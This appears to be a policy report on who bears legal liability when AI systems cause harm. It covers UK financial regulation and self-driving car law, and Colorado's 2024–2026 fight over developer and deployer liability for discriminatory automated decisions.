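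The taskforce suggests that a software firm that has issued updates to deal with risks is more likely to have taken on a duty of care, so a firm might conclude that it is legally safer to leave its product alone. A&O Shearman thinks this danger is small, because neglecting a known fault makes both an accident and a finding of carelessness more likely. The EU's directive avoids the problem by making manufacturers liable for the lack of an update needed for safety.

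### What financial firms told Parliament

Banks and insurers are among the heaviest users of AI in Britain. According to a Bank of England survey, 95% of insurance firms use it. Two regulators oversee banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the firms' financial soundness. In February 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into AI in the sector.

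Three trade bodies gave evidence together that May: UK Finance, for banks and payment firms, the Association of British Insurers (ABI), and AFME, for the large investment banks. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the two banking bodies called the existing rules fit for purpose when asked whether AI regulation in their sector needed to change. The ABI's David Otudeko also liked the regulators' approach of applying the same rules whatever technology a firm uses, although he found the requirements "a little bit fragmented". UK Finance wanted more guidance in some areas. AFME's Amandeep Luther asked the government to seek common rules with other countries or have the rules recognised as equivalent, and complained that the EU's AI Act treats a global bank with elaborate controls the same as a technology firm using AI for the first time.

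None of them asked Parliament to make model providers liable. Jana Mackintosh of UK Finance came closest. When an MP raised the power of the large technology companies, she replied that there was more to do "to make sure that they can be held accountable" for the risks they bring into finance. But she was talking about technology and social media companies in general, gave fraud as her first example, and did not propose a rule for AI models.

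The associations said that their members already controlled the risk from AI suppliers. Luther told MPs that banks investigate a supplier before signing and write contract terms on data and on how models are trained and operate. The checks are stricter when the bank would use the model for something critical. This may well be true of the banks that AFME represents, which are among a software company's most valuable customers, but a small insurer that buys the same model on standard terms is unlikely to get the same promises.

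MPs also asked whether the industry depended on too few AI companies. Mackintosh and Luther thought open models reduced the danger, since a bank can run one on its own computers. Luther added that two firms could get different results from the same model by using different data and applying it for different purposes. That is a fair answer to the fear that every trading desk will sell at the same moment, but it is less convincing about faults in the model itself, which could affect both firms whatever their data.

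Much of the regulators' method assumes that a bank can open up its own software, as another of Luther's examples shows. Luther recalled a case in which a regulator asked a bank to explain a model, and an independent expert went through the source code line by line with the engineer. Otudeko expected insurers to share a model and its data with the regulator if asked. A firm can do this with a model it built, but a bank that uses a laboratory's large language model over the internet has no source code to show. Even if it had the code, reading it line by line would not explain why the model refused a particular loan.

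### How senior managers stay responsible

British financial regulation holds individuals accountable for what a firm does. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of the parts of the business they run. A regulator can fine or ban a manager if the firm broke a rule in a part of the business the manager was responsible for, and the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

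Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model, and an update by the supplier causes the model to reject many creditworthy applicants. The regulator would ask the responsible manager at the bank whether the contract required notice of updates, whether the bank tested the new version, how soon it noticed the rejections and whether it could go back to the old version. The engineers who made the update answer to the supplier, which the regulator does not supervise. The bank cannot defend itself by blaming the supplier, because a regulated firm that outsources an important function remains fully responsible for its regulatory obligations.

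Otudeko described the effect on an insurer's risk chief: "It is essentially on their head if they do not do it properly". He saw this as a good reason for firms to be careful, and advised them not to adopt technology they do not understand. Regulators took the same position at a later hearing that October, where the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records them describing the people in charge as "on the hook".

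The rule puts pressure on the person at the bank who can test a model, switch it off or refuse to buy it, but not directly on the company that can retrain it. How well the rule works therefore depends on the bank's bargaining power with that company. Managers can also protect themselves without improving anything for customers, for example by documenting a thorough review of a model whose inner workings nobody at the bank can assess.

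A fine on a manager does not compensate the refused borrower either. She can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to pay her. The service deals with complaints against financial firms, so she could not use it against a software supplier.

### The Treasury Committee's answer and the critical third parties regime

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, MPs on the Treasury Committee concluded that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were relying on a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. They asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on who within a firm is accountable for harm. They also wanted the regulators to run AI-specific stress tests to see how firms would cope with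 a market shock that AI had caused or worsened.

The committee asked the FCA for guidance on which managers inside a firm are responsible. This weakens the industry's case, because firms would not need that guidance if the rules were as clear as the associations suggested. But the committee did not ask for responsibility to move to the suppliers.

The committee published the FCA's reply in April. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA pointed to what it was already doing, citing its talks with firms, a testing service that gives them data and computing power, and a 2024 paper on how existing rules apply to AI. That paper covers the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for their retail customers.

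The committee's remaining main recommendation was that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a company if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators can then make rules for the services the company provides to banks and insurers, investigate it and take action against it. Their rules, in force since January 2025, include requirements to manage risk, test for disruption and report serious incidents. When the committee reported a year later, the Treasury had not designated any company.

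Otudeko had praised the regime in May 2025 as a way to bring powerful suppliers "under the purview of the regulators", and the insurers' association supported it. It is the closest British financial regulation comes to a duty on AI providers, but it is meant only to prevent threats to financial stability, such as a failure at a cloud company's data centre that could stop thousands of payments. A model that runs perfectly but misjudges women with interrupted careers poses no such threat. Designating a supplier also leaves the bank's own responsibilities unchanged.

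In 2026, a review for the FCA by Sheldon Mills, one of its senior executives, examined the long-term effects of AI on retail finance, and the Treasury published an AI adoption plan for financial services. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), which discusses both alongside the taskforce's statement, identifies a growing concern about how existing rules will work as firms move from AI that helps people decide to systems that decide and act under human oversight. The senior managers regime will be harder to apply to such systems. A manager whose staff review every refused loan can show what steps they took. If an AI agent handles thousands of applications a day and staff check only a sample, the regulator has to decide how large a sample is reasonable, with little precedent to go on.

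### Self-driving cars: a named company and an insurer who pays first

Parliament took a different approach to self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation before anyone may use it as self-driving on the road. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The company must be of good repute and have the money and ability to meet its obligations. If the car drives dangerously or breaks traffic law, regulators can fine the company, order it to put things right or suspend the authorisation.

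The person behind the wheel becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. They must still insure the car, keep it roadworthy and take over driving when the car gives them enough warning to do so. A driverless taxi has no one to take over, so a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns.

A bank's senior manager has less protection than the person in a self-driving car. If a model bought from a supplier makes an error, the regulator examines what the manager did about it. If a self-driving car makes an error, the law holds the company responsible because it assumes that the company could have prevented the error and the person in the car could not.

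The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes a self-driving car's insurer compensate people injured when the car causes an accident, without requiring them to prove that anybody was careless. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was legally at fault, such as the manufacturer, and the injured person can stay out of any dispute over the software.

Insurers helped to bring this about. In 2016 the government proposed extending motorists' compulsory insurance to cover product liability, alongside the ordinary motor policy. Insurers objected and argued for a single policy covering the car whether a person or the software was driving. The government adopted that model in January 2017, after the consultation. Because the proposal changed as insurers had asked, the evidence of their influence is better here than in most of the EU contests. However, a single policy also spared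 victims a dispute over which insurer should pay.

Motor insurers had a reason to lobby for a rule under which they pay first. They already paid for most road accidents, and they might have lost much of their business if liability had moved entirely to manufacturers. They also asked for help in recovering the money. In 2017 the ABI called for access to data from the 30 seconds before an accident and the 15 seconds after it, so that insurers could tell whether the driver or the car was in control. The 2024 Act lets ministers require companies to collect and share such information but leaves the details to regulations. Insurers also wanted carmakers to stop blurring the line between driver assistance and self-driving, and the Act makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could confuse drivers about the difference.

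The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers complained in February 2026 that the 2018 Act was not working as Parliament intended. Ministers had not listed any vehicle under it, although cars that steer and control their own speed under a driver's supervision were already on British roads. Anyone injured in an accident with one of these cars still has to show that the driver was careless or that the car was defective. The association wanted the insurer's automatic liability to cover all of these cars.

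The insurer's right to claim the money back also has a weakness, because it applies only if the manufacturer or software supplier would itself have been liable to the injured person. This brings back the questions of duty, defect and causation that the taskforce found hardest. If the insurer cannot show why the car failed to brake, it has to bear the cost of the accident and will probably pass it on to motorists in their premiums.

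## Colorado, 2024 to 2025: the dispute over joint liability

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to regulate the use of AI across many industries. Its law, Senate Bill 24-205, gave developers and deployers separate duties to prevent discrimination but did not settle which of them should pay a person an AI system had treated unfairly. Legislators tried to settle this in a special session in August 2025. The main proposal was joint and several liability, under which the injured person could have collected the full amount from either the developer or the deployer.

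### What the 2024 law required

The law covered high-risk systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law required both developers and deployers, starting in February 2026, to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. In the hiring example, the software firm had to give the retailer enough information to assess the product. If the firm learned that the product had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell its customers and the state attorney general.

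The retailer had more duties. It had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification, and check every year that the product was not causing discrimination. It also had to tell applicants about the system, let them correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, let rejected applicants appeal to a human.

If a company met the law's specific requirements, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). A rejected applicant could not sue under it and would have had to rely on existing discrimination law.

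Banks and insurers had sector exemptions. An insurer subject to Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms counted as fully compliant, as did a developer that supplied it. A bank or credit union counted as compliant if its regulator examined it under guidance on high-risk AI that met the law's criteria.

Employers and schools had no such exemption. The law firm Clark Hill reports that about 200 business leaders wrote to Governor Jared Polis to express concern, and that a state task force warned in February 2025 that the law could overwhelm smaller employers. Organisations of school boards and school executives said they could not afford to comply by February 2026. Technology companies and investors mainly complained that the law would discourage innovation.

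A bill to amend the law failed in spring 2025, partly because of a dispute between developers and deployers over which of them should answer for what customers do with a model after its release, according to David Stauss, a lawyer quoted in *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* (Andrews, 2025). The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had the same problem among its own members. When Andrews asked its president, Loren Furman, what a business-friendly bill would contain, Furman said to ask the Chamber's different members, because "not everyone agrees".

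### Fewer duties in exchange for joint liability

Polis called the August session mainly to repair the state budget but also put AI on the agenda. In *Colorado's AI Act*, Simon cites an Axios Denver analysis of state records that found more than 100 companies and organisations had hired about 150 lobbyists to work on the main AI bill. Those hiring lobbyists included Amazon and major health-care companies.

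That bill, Senate Bill 4, came from Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and chief sponsor of the 2024 law. It would have removed that law's duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Instead, developers would have had to tell deployers about foreseeable risks of discrimination and what they had done to reduce them. Deployers would have had to tell people that they were using an AI system and what personal information it had used.

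In return, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), as introduced, made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for any violation of law that a deployer's use of a system had facilitated. The bill did not itself give anyone a right to sue, but an applicant who already had a discrimination claim against the retailer could presumably have used this clause to collect from the software firm.

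Under the first version's safe harbours, a developer could avoid joint liability by showing that the deployer had misused the system and that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent this. The developer also had to show either that it neither intended nor could have foreseen the misuse, or that it had specifically prohibited it in its disclosures.

On Sunday 24 August, Rodriguez offered an amendment that deleted these safe harbours. According to the Colorado Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025), a developer would share a deployer's liability if three conditions were met:

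- The deployer used the system for its intended or advertised purpose.
- The deployer used it in a manner that the developer intended or reasonably anticipated.
- Data that the deployer supplied, using its own judgement, had not materially altered the output.

The official text joins the conditions with "and", so all three had to be met. The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations* joined them with "or", which would have made developers liable far more often. (The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the clause, publishes this news site, and the site's editor is also a Chamber vice president, according to The Sum & Substance's own description.)

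Deleting the safe harbours did not always make the clause stricter for developers. The table shows how both versions apply to the hiring example if a court has found the retailer liable and the software firm took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse.

| What the retailer did | Is the firm jointly liable under the bill as introduced? | Under the Sunday amendment? |
|---|---|---|
| Used the product as advertised, without altering the output | Yes | Yes |
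| Supplied its own criteria, which materially changed the ranking | Yes | No |
| Rejected applicants without human review, which the firm had foreseen and prohibited | No | Yes |
| Used the product to choose staff for dismissal, which the firm could not have foreseen | No | No |

Most hiring products need the employer's own criteria. If courts had accepted those criteria as data involving the employer's judgement, many software firms could have avoided joint liability under the second row.

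The laboratory whose model the product uses would probably have avoided joint liability as well, because it sells a general-purpose model. The bill defined a developer as a company that builds or sells a system for such decisions, or adapts an existing one for that purpose, and the software firm fits that definition. A committee also exempted developers that release every component of a system for anyone to use and modify.

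A jury, or the judge if there was no jury, would have set each company's percentage of fault, and a company that paid more than its share could have claimed the excess from the other. But the bill did not forbid indemnities, so a software firm could still have tried to shift the cost to its customers by contract.

A draft by other legislators that session, summarised by the Colorado General Assembly, would have brought developers under the state's anti-discrimination act, so that a person could file a complaint directly against the company that built the system. An amendment by Senator Baisley would instead have made a technology's creator liable only for intentionally taking part in discrimination, directing it or knowingly aiding it. The Senate rejected the amendment 22 to 13.

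### The arguments over who should pay

Rodriguez argued that deployers accused of discrimination may not know everything about the systems they buy. At the committee hearing on 21 August, he asked Adams Price, who chaired the board of the Colorado Technology Association, whether a developer should be liable if its product causes harm when the customer has used it as intended and nobody has modified it.

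"Someone should have liability. I don't think both should have liability," Price replied. Price argued that a developer has no relationship with the consumer and cannot see directly how customers use its system. Workday's limited access to its customers' data supports the second point. But in Rodriguez's example, the product is already faulty when the customer buys it. If the developer is not liable, the only party left to hold liable is a customer that followed the instructions, and Price did not explain why that customer should pay alone.

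Rachel Beck of the Chamber's foundation told the committee that developers and deployers both "very much want to be responsible for the parts they have control over". Beck said that developers cannot control how customers adapt a system and that deployers do not design the underlying framework. This was a fair criticism of the bill as introduced, which could have made a software firm share liability for a retailer's badly chosen criteria. Rodriguez's amendment three days later largely addressed the criticism through its third condition.

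The Colorado Chamber of Commerce still objected. Its *ACTION ALERT* (2025) warned that a business only 5% at fault could have to pay all the damages. This is correct, but the alert did not mention that the business could recover the excess. If it paid damages of $100,000, it could claim $95,000 from the other company. It would bear the full amount only if the other company could not pay or a contract prevented the claim. Proportional fault would fit the Chamber's principle better, but if one company was insolvent, the applicant would lose that company's share of the damages.

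A coalition that included the Chamber and two technology associations also warned that joint liability could encourage employers to hand discriminatory decisions over to software vendors. Employers might take less care if someone else shared the cost, but the amendment applied only where the deployer was itself liable, and a careless employer would have borne a larger percentage of the fault.

The state government worried about its own liability as a deployer. Amy Bhikha, chief data officer at the governor's Office of Information Technology, told the committee that joint liability could create "substantial legal liability" for the state if vendors misused an AI system. She was referring to the bill as introduced, which made both parties liable for a violation whether or not the deployer was at fault. The Sunday amendment reduced this risk, although a state agency that was slightly at fault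 might still have had to pay an insolvent vendor's share.

### Who supported the compromise

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-004* (2025) lists the witnesses at the committee hearing and their positions before the amendment. Consumer, labour, civil-liberties and disability groups supported the bill. The Chamber, school executives, the state IT office and several technology associations wanted changes, while the technology association NetChoice opposed it. The Colorado Bankers Association was neutral. No hospital or insurance association testified in person.

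The bankers' neutrality is a little surprising, since the bill would have repealed their exemption along with the rest of the 2024 law. The committee did make some smaller concessions to banks that afternoon. As amended, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) would have exempted banks' anti-fraud tools from the new notices and let banks combine several notices into one. The hearing summary does not show who requested these changes.

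By Sunday night, top Democrats were telling colleagues they had the framework of a deal. Wilson reports in *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law* that it would have simplified the disclosures further, let people correct information about themselves and changed the liability clause. The deal had collapsed by Monday morning. Rodriguez told the Senate that "business, consumer protection advocates, labor and educators came together" but that large technology companies had refused to accept the liability. Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor, gave the same explanation.

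Technology companies did object. The Business Software Alliance said the deal "fell short". Rodriguez's claim about business is harder to confirm, because none of the press reports names a business association that endorsed the deal. In an alert dated that same Monday, the Chamber asked its members to oppose any amendment that would "shift liability onto developers".

The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that business and technology leaders defeated the deal, and mentions a backlash from public bodies. March (2025), writing for a credit-union association in *Colorado Special Session Adjourns After Six Days*, describes a stalemate among all the groups and blames none of them. Rodriguez may have meant individual businesses, or negotiators whose associations rejected the terms the next morning. It is also uncertain which liability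 clause they had accepted, because he had withdrawn his amendment on Sunday night to keep negotiating.

The educators' position fits his account more easily. Their organisations welcomed the eventual delay, and their worry about the cost of the 2024 law could also have led them to support a compromise with lighter duties.

The Chamber's opposition is odd from a deployer's point of view. As the Chamber explained in its alert, current law already holds employers accountable for discrimination in hiring, so joint liability would have given a retailer a second company to share the cost. The Chamber's members might have feared higher prices, fewer products or larger liabilities than they have now. But the Chamber also represents developers, and it mostly defended them in the alert.

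### Why legislators chose a delay

Opponents of the deal could seek a delay of the 2024 law instead. For developers, that was better than accepting joint liability that week, because it gave them more time to negotiate. The sponsors of a rival House bill had already reduced it to a postponement of the law until October 2026, and The Colorado Sun reports that Polis and technology leaders had hoped for a delay. Rodriguez complained that the technology industry would rather return to the 2024 law than accept the compromise.

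On Sunday night, the Senate voted 35 to 0 to remove the liability amendment, at Rodriguez's own request. Rodriguez saw no majority for a broader bill, so on Monday he replaced the entire text with a delay of the law's effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Titone withdrew as a sponsor in protest. The Senate passed the delay by 32 votes to 2. The House then passed its version by 48 to 14, and the Senate approved that version by 29 to 3 the day after its first vote. Polis signed it on 28 August, according to Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025).

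Developers avoided joint liability but still had a duty of reasonable care. Employers and schools got almost five more months to comply, but they lost the lighter duties that Senate Bill 4 offered and still had to prepare impact assessments. Banks and insurers kept their exemptions. Consumer and labour groups kept the 2024 law, including the right to appeal to a human, but they had warned before the session that a delay would reward technology companies for refusing to compromise.

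Simon, who favours the law, disputes that the technology industry won, arguing that it spent heavily on lobbying and obtained no exemptions or reductions in scope. That was true in August 2025, but the delay gave opponents another regular session to seek changes, and the legislature replaced the law in 2026.

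## Colorado, 2026: what each industry obtained in the replacement law

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaces Colorado's 2024 AI law, on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the yearly impact assessments. From 1 January 2027, developers must instead inform the companies that use their systems, and deployers must inform the people whose cases those systems help decide. The new law also settles the liability dispute of August 2025 by making the developer and the deployer each liable for its own share of the fault if an AI system contributes to unlawful discrimination.

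The law applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT) whose output materially influences a decision about a person's job, education, housing, loan, insurance, health care or essential public services.

### A closed working group and its draft

Polis convened a working group in October 2025 on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). The group met in private, and its members included the Chamber's president, Loren Furman, and Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, a patients' group. Hospital leaders also took part. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that business and technology groups often negotiated against civil-rights and labour groups. In March 2026 Polis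 announced that the group had unanimously agreed on a draft bill.

No legislators took part. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, told StateScoop that legislators were deliberately left out because of the state's open-meeting laws (*Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state’s 2024 law*). Titone had also heard that many members voted "yes with caveats", so the agreement may have been less solid than the unanimous vote suggests.

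Legislators then had little time to change the draft, because the sponsors introduced the bill on 1 May and the session ended on 13 May. At the committee hearing on 5 May, Fox warned that changes the group had not agreed to could upset the compromise. The Senate passed the bill by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the bill's official page, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Titone, who had withdrawn as a sponsor of the August 2025 bill in protest, co-sponsored this one.

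Colorado Newsline calls the bill virtually identical to the group's draft, except for how long companies have to correct a violation before the attorney general can seek penalties. The draft gave them 90 days. The bill gives them 60, and their right to this period expires in 2030. Senator Rodriguez, who also sponsored the replacement, compared the longer period to a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), differs from the bill in other ways that matter to particular industries. The draft exempted hospitals from the whole law, including the liability section, for decisions about patients, but the bill kept the liability section in force for them. The bill added an exemption for medical devices overseen by the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The draft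 let a rejected applicant ask for human review, and the bill strengthened this by requiring the deployer to provide it where "commercially reasonable".

The liability section of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) hardly changed between introduction and enactment. Legislators slightly reworded the insurers' exemption and added a general start date of 1 January 2027, where the introduced text had set a start date only for the developers' documents. The rules on who is liable for discrimination therefore came almost entirely from the closed group.

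### Who supported the bill on 5 May

The witness list in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) shows that no organisation testified against the bill at the hearing and that the group's facilitator was neutral.

| Position | Businesses, employers and professions | Consumer, labour, rights and research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Colorado Hospital Association; Colorado Association of School Executives; Colorado Technology Association; emergency physicians' state chapter | ACLU of Colorado; Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition; Community Economic Defense Project; Colorado Education Association; Colorado Consumer Health Initiative |
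| Wanted amendments | Colorado Chamber of Commerce; Consumer Data Industry Association; American Innovators Network | Consumer Reports; Towards Justice; Data & Society; Women's Foundation of Colorado; CWA Local 7799; Boulder Area Labor Council |

The technology association had opposed joint liability the previous August, and the new bill did not include it. School executives had said they could not afford to comply with the 2024 law, and the replacement required much less of them. No association of banks or insurers testified, although the Consumer Data Industry Association represents companies that supply lenders with credit data.

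The Chamber's position is harder to explain, because its president, Furman, had joined the unanimous vote in March and praised the group's work again at the hearing. The summary records only that the Chamber wanted the bill amended. The Chamber may have wanted the 90-day correction period back, since Furman had agreed to a version that included it.

Rodriguez was also unhappy with the bill, which he described as "no testing, no requirements". He blamed technology companies' spending on lobbying and said the federal government had chosen a different approach to regulating AI. Six consumer, labour and research groups also wanted changes, while five others on the same side accepted the compromise.

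### What developers and deployers must disclose

In the hiring example, the software firm must tell the retailer what its product is for, which uses are known to be harmful or inappropriate, what kinds of data it was trained on, and its known limitations and risks. The firm must also explain how to use and monitor the product and how a person should review its results. It must supply the information the retailer needs for its own notices, although it may withhold trade secrets if it tells the retailer it has done so.

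The firm must also tell the retailer about material updates within a reasonable time. This includes replacing the language model inside the product, if the firm should know that the change is likely to alter the rankings materially. A deployer that knows about an update can check the new rankings itself before relying on them. New York City's law gives employers no right to such notice.

But the firm does not have to test its product for bias, and it has to disclose only the limitations it knows about. A firm that tests thoroughly may therefore have more limitations to disclose than one that does not test. The 2024 law's duty of reasonable care would have made it riskier not to test. Discrimination law still gives the firm some reason to test, because it may have to pay damages if its product discriminates.

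The retailer must tell applicants before it uses the product to influence a decision, though a prominent public notice is enough. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the product's role in it. The applicant can ask for more information, correct inaccurate personal data and request a human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the product's output.

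The right to correct data does not extend to scores or predictions. An applicant can have a wrong employment date corrected, but cannot demand a higher score because the product undervalues career breaks. A human reviewer could still overrule the score if the review is commercially reasonable. The Act does not define "commercially reasonable", and a retailer that rejects thousands of applicants a month might argue that it cannot review every rejection.

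The laboratory that trained the underlying model probably has none of these duties. A company that makes a component counts as a developer only if it designs, markets or contracts for the component to be part of a system for such decisions. The company is not a developer if someone else builds the component into such a system without its actual knowledge. A laboratory that contracts to supply a model specifically for résumé screening could therefore become a developer, but it is likely to remain outside the Act if it sells the same model on its standard terms and does not know what the customer is building.

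### How the law divides the cost of discrimination

The liability section applies when someone sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws over a decision that a covered system materially influenced. The court divides the fault between developers and deployers according to each one's part in the violation. The section does not create joint and several liability, but leaves it in place where existing law permits it.

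A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Any one of these is enough, so a developer can be liable for a use that its salespeople advertise even if its contract forbids that use. But a developer is not liable for a use that it merely foresaw. Rodriguez's amendment of August 2025 would have covered uses that the developer "reasonably anticipated", so developers did better in 2026 on this point as well as on joint liability.

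Under the section, a developer "may be held liable" for discrimination, but the Act also states that it creates no new right to sue. It is therefore unclear whether a rejected applicant can sue a software firm that state discrimination law does not already cover. Mobley's case against Workday raises a similar question under federal law, which the section does not change.

Deployers gained most from the clause on indemnities. A contract can no longer make one party pay for the other's discrimination. If a court holds a software firm 60% responsible, the firm cannot use its standard terms to make the retailer that bought the software pay that share. A large employer likewise cannot force a small software firm to cover the employer's share. The draft already contained this ban when The Sum & Substance reported in March that the framework did not limit the enforceability of contract terms.

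The group's draft would have voided such an indemnity clause only to the extent that it covered a party's own discrimination. The enacted law omits that limit, so a court might void the whole clause, including the parts that cover other claims. Both companies can still buy insurance.

The developer can still enforce an indemnity if the deployer uses the system for something the developer did not intend or agree to, provided the developer supplied the required documents. The ban may also miss many of the laboratories' contracts, because it covers contracts for using ADMT in these decisions and any other contract between a developer and a deployer. A laboratory's general terms with a software firm may not fall into either category.

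### The liability section applied to three hiring cases

In each of these hypothetical cases, state law allows a claim against the software firm and does not impose joint liability. The court finds unlawful discrimination and awards $100,000. The percentages are illustrative.

In the first case, the retailer uses the hiring product exactly as the firm sold it. The product ranks qualified women too low, and the retailer never checks the results. The court finds the firm 60% at fault and the retailer 40%.

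In the second example, the retailer uses the product to choose which existing staff to dismiss. The firm's documents and contract exclude this use, and the firm has never advertised the product for it. The firm is not liable, even if the product was already biased when the retailer bought it. The retailer probably owes the full amount. If the contract contains an indemnity and the firm supplied its documents, the retailer might also have to pay the firm's legal costs.

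In the third example, the retailer uses the product for hiring but gives it records of past hires, most of whom were men, and the product learns to favour men. Since the firm designed the product to accept customers' records, the retailer has used it as intended, and the firm can be liable. The court assigns 80% of the fault to the retailer and 20% to the firm for failing to warn the retailer about unbalanced records.

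| | Used as sold | Used for an excluded purpose | Skewed by the retailer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm owes | $60,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Retailer owes | $40,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Injured person collects if the retailer cannot pay | $60,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Injured person collects if the firm cannot pay | $40,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |

The second case fits poorly with the idea that whoever can prevent the harm should pay for it. The retailer caused part of the risk by ignoring the instructions, but only the firm could have corrected the product's bias. Under a rule based purely on relative fault, the firm could have been liable for that bias. The exclusion encourages developers to state clearly what their products are not for, but it also rewards them for defining the permitted uses narrowly.

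The new law is less favourable to developers in the third case than the August 2025 amendment, which would have released them from joint liability. The court can ask whether the developer should have warned the retailer or made the product reject such data. A clear warning in the developer's documents could reduce its share of liability to zero.

### Exemptions for hospitals, insurers, lenders and schools

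The table sets out the main sector clauses, together with the exclusion for general chat tools.

| Who or what | What the Act provides | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Health providers and others covered by the federal health-privacy law HIPAA, and their business associates | Exemption from the Act's duties on documents, notices and human review | Duties for hiring decisions; a general notice to patients; disclosures on financial assistance; the liability section |
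| Insurers | Insurers subject to Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business | Duties for hiring decisions |
| Lenders | A notice required by federal credit law also counts under the Act if it meets the Act's requirements | Correction of data, human review and the other duties |
| Schools | Existing procedures under the federal student-records law FERPA can meet the duties on notices, correction and review | A reasonable way to request correction and reconsideration |
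| Fraud prevention, money-laundering and sanctions controls | These activities do not count as consequential decisions | Other laws, including discrimination law |
| Medical devices overseen by the FDA | Exemption from the same duties as hospitals | The liability section |
| General chat tools | They do not count as ADMT if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their usage policy forbids such use | Duties if someone does intend or configure them for such decisions |

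Hospitals got the broadest exemption among the large deployers, and the evidence that they influenced it is unusually good. The Colorado Hospital Association's *Legislative Session Recap 2026* (2026) states that hospital leaders took part in the governor's group and "secured exemptions" for organisations covered by HIPAA and their business associates. The exemption already appears in that group's draft, which supports the claim, although an association has reason to exaggerate its successes to its members.

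The exemption also means that hospitals must negotiate for some of the information that the Act entitles other deployers to receive. It covers services provided to hospitals by their business associates, which are companies that handle patient data on a hospital's behalf and include many software suppliers. These suppliers therefore do not have to give hospitals the documents or update notices that a hiring-software firm must give a retailer. The Colorado Hospital Association's guide for members, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), suggests reviewing vendor agreements to make sure developers provide the necessary information.

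Hospitals do keep the protection against indemnities, because the liability section still applies to them. (The exemption also switches off the section containing the Act's definitions, on which the liability section relies, so lawyers may dispute how the two fit together.)

Insurers kept most of their exemption, but the new law no longer extends it to the developers that supply them. An insurer should therefore still receive documents from the firm that sells it a pricing system. This is a better result for a deployer than the hospitals' exemption, because the insurer avoids duties while the law still applies to its supplier.

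Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* notes that the new law drops the conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies, including banks. A bank that refuses a mortgage because of a low score must now explain the score's role and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the application. The bank can put the explanation in the notice it already sends under federal law.

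Banks obtained narrower concessions on fraud controls and duplicate notices. Both resemble changes that a committee made to the August 2025 bill, on which the Colorado Bankers Association was neutral. This makes it less likely that the concessions were accidental, but does not show who asked for them.

The fraud exclusion became broader after March. In the group's draft, the exclusion generally did not cover facial recognition, except when it was used to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. In the enacted text, that restriction applies only to technology for complying with economic sanctions. The change, which may have been a drafting error, could benefit a shop that uses facial recognition to prevent fraud.

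Schools had warned that unlimited appeals under the 2024 law could overwhelm their staff, according to The Sum & Substance. The new law limits reviews to what is commercially reasonable and lets schools use their existing procedures for student records. Both changes address the schools' complaint, although some companies had made the same complaint about appeals.

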